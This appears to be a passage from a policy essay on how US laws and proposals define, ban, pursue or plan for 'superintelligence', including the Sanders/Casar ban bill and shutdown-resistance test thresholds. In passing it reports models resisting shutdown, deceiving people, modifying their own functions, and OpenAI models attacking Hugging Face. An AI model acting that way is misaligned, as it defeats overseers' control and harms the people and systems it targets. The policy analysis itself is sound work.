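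The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence to the president. It seems that no report of a proposal had appeared by the end of November. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, so he may have met the deadline privately.

Kratsios was instructed to reflect the capabilities in the order's opening section, which include amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. A word processor arguably does both. He could still restore the old distinction by proposing something like Bostrom's definition. But only Congress can change the statute, and if it replaced the current definition with one like Bostrom's, laws that now cover ordinary AI might no longer cover anything.

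The order puts no duties on private companies and has no penalties, but Trump has gone well beyond it. In October he posted that the White House considers people who say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis and could face a First Amendment challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

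International Business Times UK's *Fox News Host Shannon Bream Defies Trump on Air* notes that two days later there was still no such rule, and that the SEC has no power over how journalists describe technology. For listed companies, a mandatory term would work against the SEC's purpose. An investor reading that a firm "depends on super intelligence" could not tell whether the firm uses AI to sort invoices or has staked its whole business on a machine that doesn't exist.

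The new name sets almost no specific goal. Trump told the UN, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", but by his government's definition the United States has had superintelligence for decades. Under that definition, any spending on AI counts as pursuing superintelligence, and no result could show that the pursuit had failed.

### Prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a bill summary, quotes it and names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the statement's supporters.

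The institute, which was campaigning for the prohibition, also polled 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it, while 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. Because the 64 per cent combines these two groups, the result is better evidence that Americans want a delay than that they want a permanent ban.

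The statement's goal would clearly have failed if someone built superintelligence before the two conditions held. It is harder to tell when the conditions would hold, and the statement doesn't specify who would decide. A government could ask its national academy of sciences to judge whether there is a consensus, and its legislature to vote on the public's behalf.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make the prohibition permanent. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI who said that superintelligence could go "extremely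 right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

Accounts of the bill differ on which AI systems it bans. In their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar describe a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In November, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described it as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. Some present models could plausibly meet the first description, depending on which humans and tasks a court chose. The second is still broader than what most writers mean by superintelligence, since a system can surpass people without greatly exceeding the best of them. Both descriptions also cover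 AI that could disempower humanity, whatever its other abilities.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The pause would cover models that take at least 10²⁵ operations to train, a threshold the department would adjust every year. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these models during the pause, and afterwards would need federal approval to release one.

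An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million. The pause would therefore affect many start-ups as well as the largest companies. It would not affect most scientific models, since even ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, needed about a tenth of the computing set by the threshold.

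Under the bill, company decision-makers who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals outside any company, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years, and a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the bill also forbids owning or funding superintelligence, which would rule out a government programme to build it.

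Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and the next day Congresswoman Ansari asked them to put the ban at the top of their agenda. Voters in many places also opposed data centres, but Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes this partly to electricity bills and noise, so the election is weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence. Both bills were still in committee in November. They lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce them again. If Congress passes them, Trump seems likely to veto them, because he rejected mandatory licensing for new models in his June order on AI.

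One objection is that lawmakers can't ban something they can't define. A critic of the ban writing in Persuasion argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than height. Vagueness matters more in a criminal law than in a slogan, because American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to follow. Timing is also a problem, because nobody can test whether a model surpasses people until someone has trained it, and by then the crime has already happened.

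The bill partly addresses both problems. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. An inspector can test for these without measuring intelligence and before a model becomes superhuman.

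But these characteristics are broad. Poker programs deceive people whenever they bluff. HK01's list includes unauthorised cyberattacks, so OpenAI's models would have qualified when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although hardly anyone would call them superintelligent. The new department would have to decide which systems to exempt, and those decisions would determine much of what the law does in practice.

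Critics of the industry also complain that a ban accepts the picture of AI they reject. Persuasion's critic fears that frightening stories about runaway machines will crowd out more sober discussion. Yet a law can forbid something without endorsing predictions about it. The American patent office can demand a working model from anyone who claims to have invented a perpetual-motion machine, and this doesn't imply that the office believes in perpetual motion. If superintelligence is a fantasy, banning it would restrict nobody. The pause and the rules on precursors would still impose burdens, so a sceptic has good reason to judge them separately. A sceptic who mainly dislikes the power of AI executives might even welcome those parts, because they would give the decisions to a public department.

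A ban could also prevent benefits. Persuasion's critic mentions vaccines against new viruses, and a man who replied to Ansari's post said he had terminal lung cancer and hoped AI research would save him. Casar says that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill wouldn't pause specialised models below the threshold, but if the patient's best hope is a large general model, the pause would delay it, and supporters should say that they accept this delay.

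Some people who share the sponsors' fears also want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to agree on an enforceable deal, which is relevant to whether restraint in one country can last.

### Safe, personal and humanist superintelligence

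Several companies describe their goal as "safe", "personal" or "humanist" superintelligence. The adjective changes the goal only if the company would refuse to build or release a superintelligent system because it lacked that quality.

Since 1938, American law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress required them to show that it is also effective, using evidence from well-controlled studies. When officials applied the new standard to about 3,400 drug products already on the market, they found more than 1,000 ineffective. The word "effective" mattered because Congress specified the evidence and gave officials outside the companies the power to reject drugs.

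"Safe" could work the same way for superintelligence. A laboratory could decide in advance to stop training any model that resists shutdown in more than one test in 10,000, and let outside evaluators run the tests. If a promising model then resisted in one test in 1,000, the laboratory would have to stop training it, even if a competitor were close behind. If the laboratory instead chose the threshold after seeing the results, it could call almost any model safe.

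According to Arnold & Porter, the White House accord asks companies for internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. These four layers are meant to find problems and make sure the company fixes them, but none of them, as the firm describes them, sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. The accord is voluntary, though Arnold & Porter warn that a company that breaks its public promises could face legal action for deceiving customers or investors. A promise to hire an auditor is much easier to enforce this way than a promise to be "safe", since courts tend to treat vague praise of one's own product as ordinary salesmanship.

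"Personal" describes who gets to use a superintelligence. The word would change Meta's decisions if, for instance, it led the company to give most of its computing power to customers even when using it for AI research would be more profitable. It can also conflict with "safe". Releasing a model that could explain how to make a dangerous virus would widen access but reduce safety, so a law with both adjectives would need to rank them.

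Microsoft's use of the word "humanist" makes the largest difference, if the company means it. A firm that limits its systems to particular fields and restricts their autonomy will forgo some more capable systems. A law with the same purpose could state those limits directly, which would be clearer than leaving a court to interpret "humanist".

### Specific goals and tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed building powerful AI tools but not superintelligence in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car acts on its own but only on roads. Aguirre would put the strictest rules and legal liability on systems that combine all three, and lighter ones on the rest. He also proposed capping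 the computing used to train any model at 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold for the bill's pause.

The best-known objection to this approach predates the essay. Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools tend to lose to agents in the market, because a system that has to wait for a person to approve every step is slower and less useful. This has largely happened. The chatbots of 2023 mostly answered questions, and by 2026 their successors were writing software for hours without supervision, because customers would pay for it. A policy of building only tools therefore can't rely on companies to prefer them and needs legal limits on autonomy. Those limits may be easier to enforce than limits on intelligence, since an inspector can check whether a system needs permission before it spends money or runs code.

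Specific goals don't have to involve rules about AI. In 2016 the US Department of Energy launched a research consortium to make a battery that would store 500 watt-hours per kilogram and last 1,000 charging cycles. Five years later its researchers reported a cell that stored 350 and lasted 600. Anyone could see that they had made progress but had not reached the target. A June 2026 executive order on quantum computing (Federal Register, 2026) aims to deliver at least one quantum computer for scientific work to a Department of Energy site, which is similarly easy to check.

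The Genesis Mission, the government's AI programme for science, is less exact. Its order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens with a global race for "technology dominance", which has no defined end point, and lists whole fields as priorities. But it also includes duties that officials can verify. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, the Department of Energy had 120 days to catalogue datasets for AI research. According to BillTrack50's summary, a Senate bill, S. 3952, would go further by offering prizes for solving federal "grand challenges" in AI. The government would pay for results and let competitors choose their methods.

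Specific goals are limited to what someone has thought of in advance. A funder in 2004 who paid only for defined results would probably have rejected Geoffrey Hinton's small programme on neural networks. A government that adopts specific goals should therefore keep some money for research with no particular use in view, which it can do without making superintelligence a goal.

### Contingency planning

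Governments can also plan for superintelligence without trying to build or ban it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. It must study how AI might develop, including towards AGI, consider what rival countries are doing, and propose policies for evaluating and controlling systems more advanced than today's. Congress asked for a report by the end of January 2027.

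The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would support this kind of planning with a testing programme meant to give Congress data, so that rules rest on "empirical testing". It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the ban bill's threshold. It also has its own definition of artificial superintelligence, which Congress Docket says includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The executive branch uses nearly the same term for spam filters, and if Congress passed both bills unchanged, two American laws would define artificial superintelligence differently.

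A contingency plan is hard to judge because the event may never happen. If superintelligence has not arrived by 2040, the planners can say they were ready, and nobody can prove them wrong. Exercises partly solve this problem. In 2016, British officials simulated an influenza pandemic and found that the country could not cope with a severe one. They had still not acted on all the lessons when COVID-19 arrived. The public inquiry later concluded that Britain had also prepared for the wrong pandemic, by planning mainly for influenza.

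People planning for superintelligence could make the same mistake if they rehearsed only a sudden takeover by one machine. It would be better to also rehearse slower, more ordinary events, such as a model that makes cyberattacks cheap or puts a million clerks out of work in a year. These plans would be useful even to a government that thinks superintelligence is unlikely.

Members of a military committee are supposed to prepare for what rivals might build, and the easiest recommendation is that their own side should build it first. Congress could guard against this by asking the committee to assess at least one option in which nobody builds it.

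### A billion dollars under each goal

Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend on a five-year research programme. The law that creates the programme could state its goal in any of these ways.

| Goal in the law | What the money pays for | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win Super Intelligence | Anything that counts as AI | Whatever officials choose to announce | Nothing anyone could identify |
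| Prevent superintelligence | Inspectors, chip tracking, tests for forbidden abilities | Nobody builds it, and inspectors catch violations planted to test them | Someone builds it, or inspectors miss the planted violations |
| Build safe superintelligence | Large general models and safety research | A superintelligence that passes tests chosen in advance | No superintelligence, or one that fails the tests |
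| Find new antibiotics | Whatever methods seem most likely to work | Ten new drugs against resistant bacteria ready for human trials | Fewer than ten |
| Be ready for superintelligence | Model testing, emergency exercises, backup systems | Officials handle surprise exercises and real incidents | An incident they can't handle |

In the first year, a group of universities asks for $200 million to train a general model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The universities say the model will discover antibiotics.

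An official told to win Super Intelligence can approve the universities' request. She could also approve software for scheduling tractor repairs, and the goal gives her no basis for choosing between them. If the law's purpose is to prevent superintelligence, she will reject the universities' request because her budget is for inspectors. Under the ban bill, the universities couldn't start training until the new department had written its rules, no matter who paid.

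If the goal is safe superintelligence, she will ask how far the model advances general AI and whether it can pass the safety tests. Antibiotics would be welcome but not required, so the universities could get their funding renewed for good benchmark results even if they found no drugs.

If the goal is antibiotics, she compares the model with other ways of finding them. Suppose the model has a 30 per cent chance of producing four promising drugs and otherwise produces none, for an average of 1.2. If specialised laboratories could find two for the same $200 million, they should get the money. If new evidence raises the model's chance of success above 50 per cent, she should fund the model instead. She can decide this without an opinion about superintelligence.

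An official preparing for superintelligence would probably refuse to pay for the training but might offer the universities $5 million to let her inspectors study the model. The inspectors would learn what such a system can do, and she would have $995 million left for exercises and backup systems.

A government could split the budget, for example by spending $800 million on antibiotics and $100 million each on inspection and emergency planning. These goals are compatible because none of them requires building superintelligence. Building a safe superintelligence is incompatible with a permanent ban, but not necessarily with the Future of Life Institute's conditional one. A government could forbid anyone to build superintelligence while paying for safety research, which might eventually produce the scientific consensus that the institute asks for.
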